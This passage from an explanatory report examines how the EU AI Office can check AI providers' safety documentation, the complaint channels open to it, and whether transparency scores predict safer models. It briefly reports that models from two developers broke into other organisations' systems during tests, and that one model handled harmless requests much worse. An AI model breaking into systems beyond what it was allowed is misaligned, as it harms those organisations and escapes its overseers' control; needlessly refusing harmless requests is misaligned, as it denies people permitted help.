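Staff numbers limit how much the AI Office can check. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. That should be enough to check whether documents are complete. Applying all 242 questions to 30 companies' summaries, at two minutes per question, would take one official 242 hours, or about six weeks. Repeating a provider's safety tests takes much longer. In the laboratory trial with novices, for example, the practical work alone took eight weeks.

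The Office can get some help from people who already know where a document is wrong. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels that opened alongside the new powers. Anyone can file a complaint, people who work with a provider can report it confidentially, and downstream developers can complain about inadequate documentation. The maker of a CV tool who asked for bias results and got a paragraph of boilerplate could use the third channel, attaching the request and the reply so that an official can judge them in a few minutes.

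### Whether a high score means a safer model

There are good reasons to expect some connection between detailed documentation and safety. A company can't honestly publish a test result without running the test, and it may fix what it finds. Outsiders can also point out mistakes in a detailed document. The earlier comparison on the FORTRESS safety test fits this pattern, since Claude Fable 5, from a company known for long system cards, handled harmful requests better than Inkling, which has a short card. But this is a single pair of models, and Fable 5 did much worse on the harmless requests. Its developer also has far more money to spend on safety, which could explain both the longer document and the better result.

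The transparency index offers stronger evidence that more disclosure does not always mean a safer model. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and discussed the results with the researchers. A company can gain points this way in a few weeks without changing its model.

The incidents of 2026 are also a reason not to trust a document just because it is detailed. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of the most detailed system cards in the industry, and both scored well above xAI and Midjourney on the index. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic still broke into other organisations' systems during tests. But the public knows about these cases partly because the companies disclosed them, and a company that kept quiet about a similar incident would look safer than either.

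Incident counts have the same flaw. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Average transparency scores fell over the same period, but this is almost no evidence that one trend caused the other, because many more people were using AI and the database over-represents English-language news and well-known companies.

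A fair test would compare models of similar ability, because a weak model may be harmless however little its developer publishes. Independent testers would run the same safety tests on all of them and compare the results with the disclosure scores. Even then, 13 companies is a small sample, so the correlation would have to be above about 0.55, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, for chance to be an unlikely explanation by the usual standard.

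Until someone does this, a customer can use a high score as a sign that a model will be easier to check. The maker of the CV tool could start with the better-documented model, repeat the provider's published career-gap test on a few hundred of its own CVs, and see whether the results roughly match.
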